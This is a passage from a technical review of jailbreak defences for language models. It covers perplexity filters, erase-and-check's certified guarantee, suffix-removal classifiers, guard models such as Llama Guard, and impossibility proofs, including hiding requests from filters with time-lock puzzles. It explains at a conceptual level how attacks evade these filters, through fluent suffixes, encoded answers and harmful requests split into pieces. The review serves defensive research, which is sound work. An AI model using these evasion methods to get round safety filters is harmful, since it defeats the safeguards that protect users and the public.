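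*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) applies a perplexity limit to actual jailbreaks. Its filter scores text from counts of short word sequences rather than with a neural network, partly because perplexities from different language models are not comparable. Under this limit, attacks succeeded less often than earlier papers had reported, but search attacks adapted to the filter still worked. A perplexity limit therefore seems to make attacks harder, but it is not a sufficient defence by itself.

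How much evading a perplexity filter weakens an attack also seems to depend on the target model. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) tested suffixes that other researchers had altered to evade these filters. On GPT-3.5, at least one of several altered suffixes worked for about 80% of requests, compared with 92.1% for unaltered ones. On GPT-4, the rates were 2.0% and 18.4%. The altered suffixes were tested on only 50 requests, so 2.0% is a single success, and the unaltered ones were tested on a different group of requests. Still, it makes sense that having to evade a filter would weaken an attack only slightly against a model that almost any suffix can break, and much more against one that few suffixes can.

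Other researchers have avoided the trade-off by generating readable text from the start. *GASP* (2024) reports suffixes with consistently low perplexity under several scoring models. That comparison did not test whether filters detected the suffixes, and a suffix with low overall perplexity could in principle contain a short improbable stretch that a filter scoring shorter windows would find.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

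Mura and colleagues ran the most informative recent test of a windowed filter. They used 159 harmful requests and 13 open models, and set the threshold so that the filter flagged 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. GCG's success rate fell to zero on every model. They then tried their own attack, which rewrites the request in ordinary words and adds no suffix. The figures below are attack success rates for five of the models, without and then with the filter.

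| Target model | GCG, no filter | GCG, filter | Readable attack, no filter | Readable attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 89.9% | 0% | 74.8% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9% | 0% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7% | 0% | 10.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.9% | 0% | 28.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 0% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The filter had little effect on the readable attack against any model. Where that attack did poorly, as on Llama-2 and GPT-OSS, the reason was mainly the target model's own training. The filter had an intermediate effect on two attacks in which a language model writes and revises the prompt. On Qwen-7B, it cut the success rate of one from 69.8% to 20.1% and the other from 56.6% to 18.9%, because their wordy prompts often contained a stretch of improbable text.

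The zeros should be read cautiously for two reasons. The GCG attacks were static, so they don't show how the filter would perform against an attacker who knew about it. The threshold is also based on very little data, since 0.5% of 600 prompts is three prompts, all from cleaned-up instruction datasets. Real users, who paste in code and make typing errors, would probably trigger the filter more often than one time in 200.

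The readable attack in that test wasn't a suffix, but *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested readable suffixes that work across many requests and take little compute to find. It used a plain perplexity filter with Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000, which blocked GCG but let through the suffixes with lower perplexity. The paper suggests that scoring the suffix alone might restore some of the lost detection. In practice, the start of the suffix is unknown, so scoring the text in windows is probably the closest equivalent. The suffixes had no such advantage against an output filter that judged meaning.

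The clearest negative result comes from *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), which tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of attacks written in fluent language. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks. The paper treats this as a "deployment failure rather than a design failure", since the filter works against the attacks it was built for. That distinction is fair, but it does little to protect a company's public chatbot, because attackers choose which kind of attack to send.

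Newer defences still include perplexity filters as one of several checks. *SCI-Defense* (May 2026), a defence against texts that manipulate the rankings of AI search engines, uses a filter very similar to the 2023 one. It scores ten-token windows with GPT-2 and flags a text based on its highest-perplexity window. The filter runs locally with negligible compute and is included because the system's main judge is designed to detect persuasive writing, which a string of gibberish doesn't contain.

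A perplexity filter is worth having for a chatbot built on a small open model, which a copied GCG suffix may still jailbreak. It adds less for the leading commercial models, because copied suffixes already mostly fail against them and an attacker who searches for a new suffix can also make it readable.

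## Erase-and-check and what can be proved about filters

A perplexity filter misses suffixes that read like ordinary language. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, a defence that works the same way whether or not the suffix is readable. It comes with a short mathematical proof that it blocks a whole class of attacks, including undiscovered ones. The conditions of the proof also show the limits of this protection.

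### Checking shortened copies of the prompt

Because a suffix attack leaves the request intact, deleting the right number of tokens from the end recovers it, and a filter that recognises the plain request can flag it. The defender doesn't know how long the suffix is, so erase-and-check tries every length up to a limit, d:

1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains.
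3. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
4. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any version. Otherwise send the original prompt, unshortened, to the target model.

The safety filter can be any program that classifies text as harmful or harmless, including Llama Guard or another guard model that judges meaning. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. They instructed Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta, to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts.

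In the erase-and-check paper's worked example, the suffix has six tokens and d = 10, so the filter checks the full prompt and ten shortened versions. The first five deletions leave part of the suffix in place, and the sixth leaves exactly the original request. The last four also remove the end of the request, and it makes no difference whether the filter flags those versions.

### The guarantee and its proof

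The claim is that if the safety filter flags a request on its own, erase-and-check blocks that request followed by any suffix of at most d tokens.

Erase-and-check runs F on r + s with the last i tokens erased, for every i from 0 to d. Since s has at most d tokens, one of these erasures removes exactly s and leaves r. F flags r, and a single flag is enough to block the prompt.

The proof assumes nothing about the suffix except its length, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the filter, including its weights, and writes the suffix in fluent English. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 checks per prompt cover all of them.

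Llama 2's verdict on the same text can vary from run to run. For a filter like this, the guarantee becomes an inequality between probabilities:

Pr(erase-and-check blocks r + s) ≥ Pr(F flags r)

Over a set of requests, the detection rate under attack therefore can't fall below the filter's detection rate on the same requests without a suffix. This let Kumar and colleagues certify their defence without running any attacks, by measuring how many requests the filter flagged without a suffix. The certified detection rate was 92% for Llama 2 on the 520 requests in AdvBench, the collection published with GCG, and 100% for DistilBERT on the 120 of those requests that were kept out of its training and tuning.

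An attack on the DistilBERT filter alone shows how much the erasing contributes. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to search for tokens that make the filter classify a harmful prompt as harmless. Adding twelve of these tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero. Inside erase-and-check, the same filter still detects 100% of those requests, because one of the texts it checks is the harmful prompt without the added tokens.

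Certified defences in computer vision usually run a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and take the majority label, which protects against errors in both directions. Kumar and colleagues needed protection in only one direction, since a user has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful, so one flagged version can be enough to label the whole prompt harmful. They showed that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could never certify a suffix longer than d/2, because too many of the versions would then contain the attacker's text.

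SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and goes by how the target model responds to the majority of them. Its guarantee assumes that a suffix always stops working once enough of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, write that this assumption "rarely holds in practice" and replace it with a probability estimated from data on attacks. This is more realistic, but unlike erase-and-check's guarantee, it depends on an estimate from known attacks that may not hold for new ones.

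### Requests the filter doesn't recognise

The guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter detects when no adversarial suffix is attached. With Llama 2 as the filter, 8% of the AdvBench requests had no certified protection, and Kumar and colleagues describe the method as ineffective for those requests.

DistilBERT's 100% also calls for caution. A true miss rate of up to about 2.5% would be statistically consistent with no misses among 120 requests. More importantly, those requests came from the same rather uniform collection as the training requests, and an attacker can choose a less obvious wording. If F doesn't flag that wording on its own, the proof doesn't apply, and the attacker can add any suffix that works on the target model. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work.

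*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tries to address this gap by verifying the guard classifier over defined regions of similar harmful content, rather than testing it on individual prompts. It calculates whether the classifier's score exceeds the threshold everywhere in a region. If the score falls short anywhere, the calculation reveals a "safety hole". This could support a stronger claim than a detection rate on 120 requests, but someone still has to define the regions, and the result wouldn't cover harmful requests outside them.

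The proof also assumes that the prompt's tokens are the request's tokens followed by the suffix's tokens. But the attacker sends text, which the defender's software splits into tokens. If the last letters of the request and the first letters of the suffix merge into one token, deleting tokens can't leave exactly r. The filter would probably still flag a version of the request missing part of one word, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

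### False alarms

Each additional check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. With d = 20 there are 21 checks. If each had a 1% false alarm rate and the errors were independent, the share of harmless prompts blocked would be

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.19

or 19%. To keep the total at 1%, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05%.

Assuming that the checks err independently is pessimistic here. Two neighbouring versions differ by one token, so a filter that correctly passes one will usually pass the other, and a harmless prompt wrongly flagged at one length will often be wrongly flagged at several. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, the total share flagged could be anywhere from 1%, if every error fell on the same prompts, to 21%, if no prompt was wrongly flagged twice.

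Shortening a harmless prompt can also make a filter flag it when the full prompt would have passed. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill" without its last three words. To address this, Kumar and colleagues told the Llama 2 filter to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short or incomplete, and they included shortened harmless prompts in the DistilBERT filter's training data.

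The results were much better than 19%. At d = 20, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of 520 harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98% of 120, so DistilBERT wrongly blocked about two. Wrongly blocking 2 to 3% of harmless prompts is still a lot for a public system, where nearly all prompts are harmless.

These harmless prompts were also easy to classify. ChatGPT wrote them, on subjects such as Halloween traditions and supply and demand, and they averaged about 15 tokens. Deleting 20 tokens from a prompt of that length leaves nothing, so several of the 21 checks were on empty text. The rate for real users is hard to predict. In a prompt of 500 tokens, all 21 versions would be nearly identical, so the filter would probably make the same errors on them. But real prompts also include questions about medicines, weapons in fiction and computer security, which this test set largely lacked.

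### Longer suffixes and tokens added elsewhere

The guarantee does not cover suffixes longer than d tokens. This matters in practice because the experiments in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* needed suffixes far longer than 20 tokens to break models with extra training against such attacks. A defender can raise d, but the number of checks rises in proportion. All the checks run on the safety filter, and the target model runs only once, after the prompt has passed. Khachaturov and Mullins instead describe the checks as repeated passes through the target model, which would require far more compute. Erase-and-check was up to 20 times faster with DistilBERT as the filter than with Llama 2.

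The number of versions to check rises much more steeply if the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues extended the method to two such cases. If the attacker inserts a single unbroken block, the program has to delete each block of up to d tokens in turn. If the attacker scatters tokens through the request, it has to delete each combination of up to d tokens in turn. The proof still works because one of the deletions removes exactly what the attacker added. For a request of 15 tokens with 20 added tokens, the numbers of versions to check are as follows.

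| Where the added tokens can be | Versions to check with d = 20 |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 511 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 29 billion |

Protecting against a single block is practical with a small filter. With DistilBERT and d = 20, the checks took 0.30 seconds per prompt on one data-centre graphics processor and passed 98.3% of harmless prompts. With Llama 2, Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens because the checks had become too slow and inaccurate. Allowing two separate blocks roughly squares the number of versions to check.

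Erase-and-check becomes impractically slow when it must cover more than a few scattered tokens. Even with DistilBERT, the time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way, and included the case to show that the framework could handle new types of attack.

Erase-and-check also has faster versions that give up the guarantee. One checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. With a 30% sample, it detected over 90% of the prompts that DistilBERT had misclassified as harmless, in less than 0.03 seconds each. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most raises the filter's harm score. It detected over 94% after nine deletions and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts.

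The attacks in those tests targeted the filter but were not designed around the erasing. The sampled version's result therefore depends on the filter also flagging partly erased prompts, which is not guaranteed. In the worst case, with a 20-token suffix and d = 20, the filter flags only the request with the whole suffix erased, and a 30% sample includes that version 30% of the time.

Newer certified defences try to cover changes throughout the prompt with a reasonable amount of computation. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that repeatedly removes random parts of the prompt and bases its decision on the combined results. The guarantee covers a limited number of changed tokens. Models often do badly with incomplete prompts, so the method also trains the model to cope with missing text. On Llama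 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 74.3% for older methods that alter individual characters.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes disrupting the prompt and then repairing it to address the same loss of usefulness. Its theoretical analysis applies to smoothing defences in general, and the method remained effective against adaptive attacks.

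### Removing the suffix instead of blocking the prompt

Khachaturov and Mullins chose speed over a guarantee. Their defence, Adversarial Suffix Filtering, tries to find the suffix and cut it out. It relies on the target model's refusal training to catch harmful requests and doesn't check for harm itself.

A segmentation model first splits the prompt into pieces of roughly a sentence each. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, then labels each piece as ordinary text or part of a suffix. Simple rules correct some likely mistakes. For example, a flagged piece between two ordinary ones counts as ordinary, because a real suffix rarely appears in the middle of normal text. The program deletes whatever is still flagged and sends the rest to the target model. It can raise a warning instead.

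To train the classifier, Khachaturov and Mullins attached suffixes to harmless instructions. They used part of a collection of 419,429 suffixes, which came from GCG and from language models that other researchers had trained to write suffixes. On new combinations of the same kinds of suffixes and instructions, the classifier reached an F1 score of 98.4%. (F1 is like F2 but gives misses and false alarms equal weight.) The two models together have 387 million parameters and examine each prompt once, so running them beside a large chatbot takes little extra compute.

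Khachaturov and Mullins summarise the result as an attack success rate below 4%. Their detailed figures, which count an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked, are less uniform.

| Target model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, newer suffix generator | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | 18.4% | 3.9% |

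The 16.9% on GPT-3.5 shows a weakness of deletion. The filter removed exactly the suffix in 76.4% of cases and the whole prompt in another 2.9%. In the remaining cases, about one in five, it cut too little or too much. In one of these, two natural-looking leftover words were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply. Khachaturov and Mullins reasonably blame the model's poor refusal training, but poorly trained models are also the ones that most need a filter.

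The Adversarial Suffix Filtering paper includes no adaptive test, so it is unknown how the filter would do against a search that took its classifier into account. The closest test used suffixes altered to evade perplexity filters. The filter cut their success rate on GPT-3.5 from 80% to 18% with one alteration and from 78% to 16% with the other. This shows that it detects more than high perplexity, but the suffixes were not designed to evade this filter. The main tests also favoured the filter, because their suffixes came from the same family of generators as the training data.

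When the program raises a false alarm, it can silently delete part of a harmless prompt, and the user then gets an answer to a different question. Khachaturov and Mullins measured the effect on standard tests. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5% on two tests where the model writes an answer, but it fell by 3.0 to 5.1% on two tests of common-sense reasoning. They consider this minimal, and it might be for a company whose users mostly paste in ordinary text, but a 5% drop is a noticeable loss in exchange for protection against one type of attack.

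### Defining harmful output and enforcing the definition

Erase-and-check enforces the safety filter's definition of harm without improving it. If the filter classifies a request as harmless, so does the whole procedure. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* extends this distinction to all defences, which need both a definition of unacceptable output and a way to enforce it, and can fail at either. The paper defines any output containing the word "purple" as unsafe. Because this definition is unambiguous, any failure is one of enforcement.

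Defences applied to the input enforced even this definition badly. One had ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt to break up any suffix, then passed the result to a target model already trained to avoid the word. In static tests, this kept the word out of at least 99.6% of answers on all three models. Attacks adapted to the paraphrasing reduced that to between 10.2% and 37.5%. The perplexity filter stopped only 0% to 24.2% of attacks adapted to it. Both defences relied on signs of an attack, such as strange wording, which an attacker can remove and still get the forbidden answer.

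An output filter can enforce the purple rule perfectly by searching the answer for the word. The same approach works on some real safety tests because the filter can use the program that scores the test. DecodingTrust, a test of toxic language, scores answers with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. When researchers also used Perspective API as an output filter, measured toxicity fell to zero on all five models tested, from between 32.0% and 92.1%. Scores on a set of ordinary reading questions didn't change. The filter could hardly fail this test, and the result doesn't account for toxic answers that Perspective API doesn't recognise.

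A poor definition does damage no matter how well a filter enforces it. The researchers repeated the reading test using the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of jailbreak tests, as the output filter. It rejected 64.3% of Llama 2's answers to harmless questions, and Llama 2's score on the test fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. HarmBench uses the classifier to judge replies to harmful requests, so the reading questions were unfamiliar material, but a public filter would constantly receive such material.

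### Coded answers and harmless pieces

A filter that searches for the word "purple" would pass an answer that spelled the word in code. That answer is safe by the paper's definition, which concerns only a string of letters. Most real rules concern information, and someone who can decode the answer gets the same information. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *LLM Censorship* what a filter can achieve under rules about information.

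The argument begins with programs, which chatbots often write. Suppose a company wants to block every program that would ever do some forbidden thing. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, states that no general method can decide correctly for all programs whether their behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have it and others don't. For any program A, one can write a program B that first runs A and then does the forbidden thing. B does the forbidden thing only if A finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can do this.

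Rice's theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter can still classify most programs correctly, and it can block any program it can't analyse if the company accepts the false alarms.

Their own theorem applies to answers of limited length. It has these assumptions:

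- The target model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the answer, and the output filter doesn't know which code the user has in mind.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

The filter must therefore permit either every answer or none. Suppose it permits one text, w, and forbids another, y. Some reversible code turns y into w. The model might have produced w by applying that code to y, in which case the user can recover y. By the last assumption, the filter must then forbid w, which contradicts the supposition.

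The theorem is correct but proves less than it seems to. The code that connects an arbitrary pair of texts may contain all the information in y, so a user who has the code has nothing left to learn. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which answers a filter permits, and would have to use a general method such as encryption. A filter can often detect that encrypted text is unreadable and block it. The theorem also covers only filters that read the answer alone, not those that also read the prompt, where the user has to describe the code. Glukhov and colleagues argue, however, that judging such instructions raises the problem with programs again.

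In 2023, models often made mistakes in arithmetic, so it was doubtful whether a model could apply any code reliably. Glukhov and colleagues expected that tools for running programs would remove this obstacle. Many current models have such tools, so the assumption is more realistic now.

They describe another limit that doesn't depend on encoded text. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. For example, a function that records keystrokes and one that sends a file by email both have legitimate uses, but together they can form spyware. A filter that checks one exchange at a time cannot take the others into account. The danger is limited because the user must already understand how the pieces fit together. At the extreme, a user could obtain a forbidden text letter by letter, but only by already knowing the text.

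Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat filtering as a computer security problem. In that field, perfect detection is rarely available, and defenders also monitor users and restrict what each one can do. This makes it doubtful that any useful filter could satisfy a demand to block all jailbreaks, such as the official demand concerning Claude Fable 5, though it doesn't make adversarial suffixes harder to stop.

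### Filters with less computing power than the target model

Companies usually want a filter that is much smaller than the model it protects, since it has to run on every exchange. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference in size can be fatal to an input filter. Their main theorem has these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the target model and can't see its weights while in use.
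- Ordinary prompts vary enough that a message could be hidden in the choice of words.
- A type of cryptography known as a time-lock puzzle is secure.

So for any source of ordinary prompts, there is a target model and a way to write harmful prompts for it such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from ordinary ones much better than by guessing.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. The version in the proof starts with two secret prime numbers and their product, n. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this a fixed number of times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help.

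A toy example shows the puzzle maker's shortcut. Let the primes be 5 and 11, so n = 55, and let the task be to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 55. The solver does all ten squarings and gets 16. This is equivalent to raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker knows the primes and can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 24. Raising 2 to the power 24 also leaves a remainder of 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications, while the solver may need billions.

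In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. A language model uses random digits to choose among likely next tokens, so the attacker has one write an innocent prompt using these digits instead. The result reads like any other prompt from that model. The target model, which Ball and colleagues construct for the proof, recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it effectively can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

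A prompt's meaning can depend on a computation. If the target model has time for that computation and the filter doesn't, the model can act on something that the filter can't detect. Ball and colleagues consider using a filter as powerful as the model, but reply that a company with such a filter could use it in place of the model. Their argument is persuasive if the company distrusts the target model. A company that trusts its model but worries about its users could reasonably run a second large model as a filter, although it would pay roughly twice as much for each answer.

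They also prove that even much more powerful input filters fail when the target model holds a secret key. Those results concern a model that cooperates with the attacker. Another result covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, as Adversarial Suffix Filtering does, if the rewriting stays within certain limits.

Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way. They defend the result by noting that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real attacks. In 2016, an attacker used a supposedly theoretical flaw to steal over 60 million dollars from a program on the Ethereum network. The theorem is a good reason to doubt claims that an input filter catches everything. But it proves only that some vulnerable model exists, not that any current chatbot is vulnerable, and it doesn't give the rate at which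 existing filters fail.

Ordinary suffix attacks are also very different from the hidden prompts in the proof because they leave the request in plain text, so the theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee for erase-and-check. That guarantee covers short additions to requests that the filter recognises, whereas a request hidden in the choice of words doesn't appear in any of the shortened prompts. An output filter could still catch the answer to a hidden request, because the model in the proof gives almost the same answer as an ordinary model gives to the plain request.

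Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the target model. It again assumes secure time-lock puzzles, and also that the harmfulness of an answer depends on something neither the model nor the filter can look up, such as its eventual consequences. Under these assumptions, a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. Their example of hard-to-judge harm is a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. They note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. An attacker who wants usable instructions would gain little from the hidden answers in this proof, because a person would take as long as the filter to solve the puzzle.

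## Llama Guard and other guard models that judge meaning

Erase-and-check works only if its safety filter detects the harmful request, and perplexity filters don't assess the request's meaning. A guard model processes a prompt or an answer much as a chatbot would, but outputs a verdict on whether it is safe. In principle, it can flag a harmful request whether the suffix is gibberish or fluent English. But a guard model is itself a language model, so an attacker can search for suffixes that work on it too.

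### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Newer versions have replaced it, but its design is still common. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) defines six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Each category has guidelines for deciding what is harmful. For example, if a user expresses an intention to hurt themselves, even a supportive answer counts as harmful if it doesn't point to health resources.

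Meta built the dataset for Llama Guard from the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had published. A Llama model then wrote answers, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's red team, whose job is to find harmful behaviour in models, labelled each prompt and each answer separately as safe or unsafe and recorded the category. Meta used three-quarters of the 13,997 labelled pairs for training and the rest for testing. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 166 about weapons, a category that includes guns, explosives, and chemical and biological agents.

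Inan and colleagues then trained Llama 2, in its seven-billion-parameter version, for about one pass through these examples. Each example follows a template with four parts:

1. An instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's.
2. The harm categories and their guidelines.
3. The conversation.
4. The required format for the verdict.

The verdict starts with a single token, "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists the categories. A company that wants a score instead of a yes or no can use the probability of the first token. Write z_u and z_s for the raw scores that the model gives to "unsafe" and "safe". If the other tokens have negligible probability, then

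p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_u − z_s)))

The probability of "unsafe" is about 95% when z_u exceeds z_s by 3, 50% when the two are equal, and about 5% when z_u is lower by 3. The company blocks the text if the probability is above a chosen threshold. The decision therefore depends on the difference between z_u and z_s, and anyone with the guard's weights can compute how each token of the prompt affects that difference.

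Putting the categories in the template lets a company change them without retraining the model. To make the guard follow the list it was given, Inan and colleagues removed categories at random during training. If they removed the category that an example violated, they relabelled the example as safe.

Inan and colleagues measured Llama Guard's performance across all thresholds with a score that combines the detection rate and the share of alarms that are genuine, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for answers on its own test data, but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. Some of that drop comes from different definitions of harm. The researchers also warned that nearly all the training data was in English and that prompt injection might alter or bypass the guard's judgement.

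### Harmful prompts, harmful answers and jailbreak style

Judging a prompt and judging an answer are different tasks. In an example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. A guard that only checks prompts would let this exchange through, because the question is acceptable and only the answer falls under criminal planning.

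When Llama Guard assesses an answer, its prompt still includes the user's messages. They help when the answer makes sense only in context, but they also contain any adversarial suffix. A company can keep the suffix out by giving the guard only the answer, but this removes the context too.

Other filters look for signs of a jailbreak instead of harmful content. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, is the best-known example. A plain harmful request contains no jailbreak, so such a detector can reasonably let it through and leave it to the target model's refusal training. It may also flag a harmless request wrapped in a jailbreak.

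*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of filter on prompts meant for Llama-3-8B, an open chat model. These are the pass rates when each filter checked the prompt.

| Prompts | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 56.2% | 0% |
| Requests with GCG suffixes | 38.0% | 8.0% |
| Requests broken up to disguise their purpose | 84.0% | 94.0% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 95.2% | 100% |

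Prompt Guard caught every handwritten jailbreak and most suffixes but missed every Bengali request. Apart from the language, those requests have none of the usual signs of a jailbreak. Llama Guard also missed nearly all of them, as expected given its English training. Most of these misses did no harm, because Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the Bengali requests even without a filter.

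### Open guard models in 2026

The ranking of open guard models depends on whose definition of harm the test uses, so it is hard to name a single leader. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, divide current guard models into two groups. WildGuard, ShieldGemma and the Llama Guard family mainly predict a label directly, while GuardReasoner, ThinkGuard and others write out some reasoning first. Islam and colleagues add that the reasoning models don't consistently do better.

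Their own model, Arbiter, writes the best case that a prompt is innocent and the best case that it is harmful, then compares the two and gives a verdict. It also lists the words that led it to flag a prompt. The eight-billion-parameter model outperformed both kinds of guard on three moderation benchmarks. Those benchmarks test whether a model recognises harmful or toxic prompts in general, so a high score is not evidence that Arbiter can withstand an optimised suffix.

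Reasoning also takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, GuardReasoner added 11.9 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for Llama Guard. GuardReasoner caught all the GCG prompts, but WildGuard caught 98% of them in less than half the time.

### Static tests with GCG suffixes

In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) trained further versions of Llama Guard on about 11,000 labelled examples, using a longer list of harms. At least three people labelled each example, and they agreed about 74% of the time, which shows how unclear the line between safe and unsafe can be. The researchers labelled ambiguous cases "needs caution", then trained one version to treat them as unsafe and another to treat them as safe. They also trained a guard from a much larger model, NeMo 43B.

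AEGIS itself is a system for choosing among several guards. Every guard starts with the same weight, and the system picks one at random in proportion to the weights. After feedback from a human reviewer or another model, it updates each weight:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The loss is larger when the guard's verdict was wrong, and η controls how quickly the weights change. With η at 0.05 and a loss of 1 for each error, a guard that has made 20 more errors than another has about 37% of the other's weight.

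Ghosh and colleagues attached 20 GCG suffixes to ten toxic queries, and none of the attacks succeeded against the four guards they tested. This was weak evidence of the guards' robustness even in 2024, because the suffixes came from searches against chat models, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Gemma, not the guards. The result does suggest that sharing a base model isn't enough for a suffix to transfer, since Llama Guard is a version of Llama 2. But the original Llama Guard failed on 67% of a different set of attacks, in which a language model wrote and revised the prompt.

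They also measured success in an unusual way, by searching the guard's output for "unsafe", "needs caution" or the name of a harm category. Many of the successful attacks made the guard produce nonsense or nothing at all, rather than classify the prompt as safe. A company could block most of these by refusing any prompt that gets no verdict.

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test at IBM, reported in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They compared 15 defences on two sets of prompts, the first with 1,844 attacks and 9,543 harmless prompts and the second with 376 attacks and 10,327 harmless prompts. They also trained several small classifiers on other prompts from the first set's sources, but on nothing from the second set's sources. The false positive rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision, detection rates and prompt counts.

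| Filter | Detection, first set | Detection, second set | False positives, first set | False positives, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| ProtectAI jailbreak detector | 21.7% | 55.1% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Small classifier (DeBERTa) | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 9.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 14.6% |

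The small DeBERTa classifier did about as well as Granite Guardian, an eight-billion-parameter guard from IBM, with fewer false positives. It needed 0.02 seconds per prompt and 0.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.95 seconds and 16 gigabytes for Granite Guardian. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either the public datasets represent real attacks well, in which case a small classifier is good enough, or larger guards generalise better but the datasets don't measure this.

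Some evidence favours the second explanation. A much simpler classifier, which uses only the words a prompt contains and ignores their order, detected 61.8% of attacks in the first set with almost no false positives, and 39.6% in the second. A filter can apparently recognise many of these attacks by their vocabulary, which an attacker can easily change.

The overall rates are also a poor measure of how well the defences stop suffix attacks. The researchers made 520 GCG prompts against Vicuna-13B and kept a fifth for testing, so at most about 100 of the 1,844 attacks were GCG prompts. The others included plain harmful questions and role-play. This is why the perplexity filter looks useless here, even though it did very well on GCG prompts in earlier studies.

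The more recent tests are better for suffixes alone. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them. The paper's own defence searches a growing collection of known jailbreaks, summaries of attack strategies and examples of harmful answers, and flags close matches. The table combines the paper's detection rates for GCG prompts with those of Zhang and colleagues. The columns show which target model the attackers optimised the suffixes against.

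| Filter | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | ChatGLM3-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 92% | 98% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama Guard | 62% | 61% | 76% | 62% |
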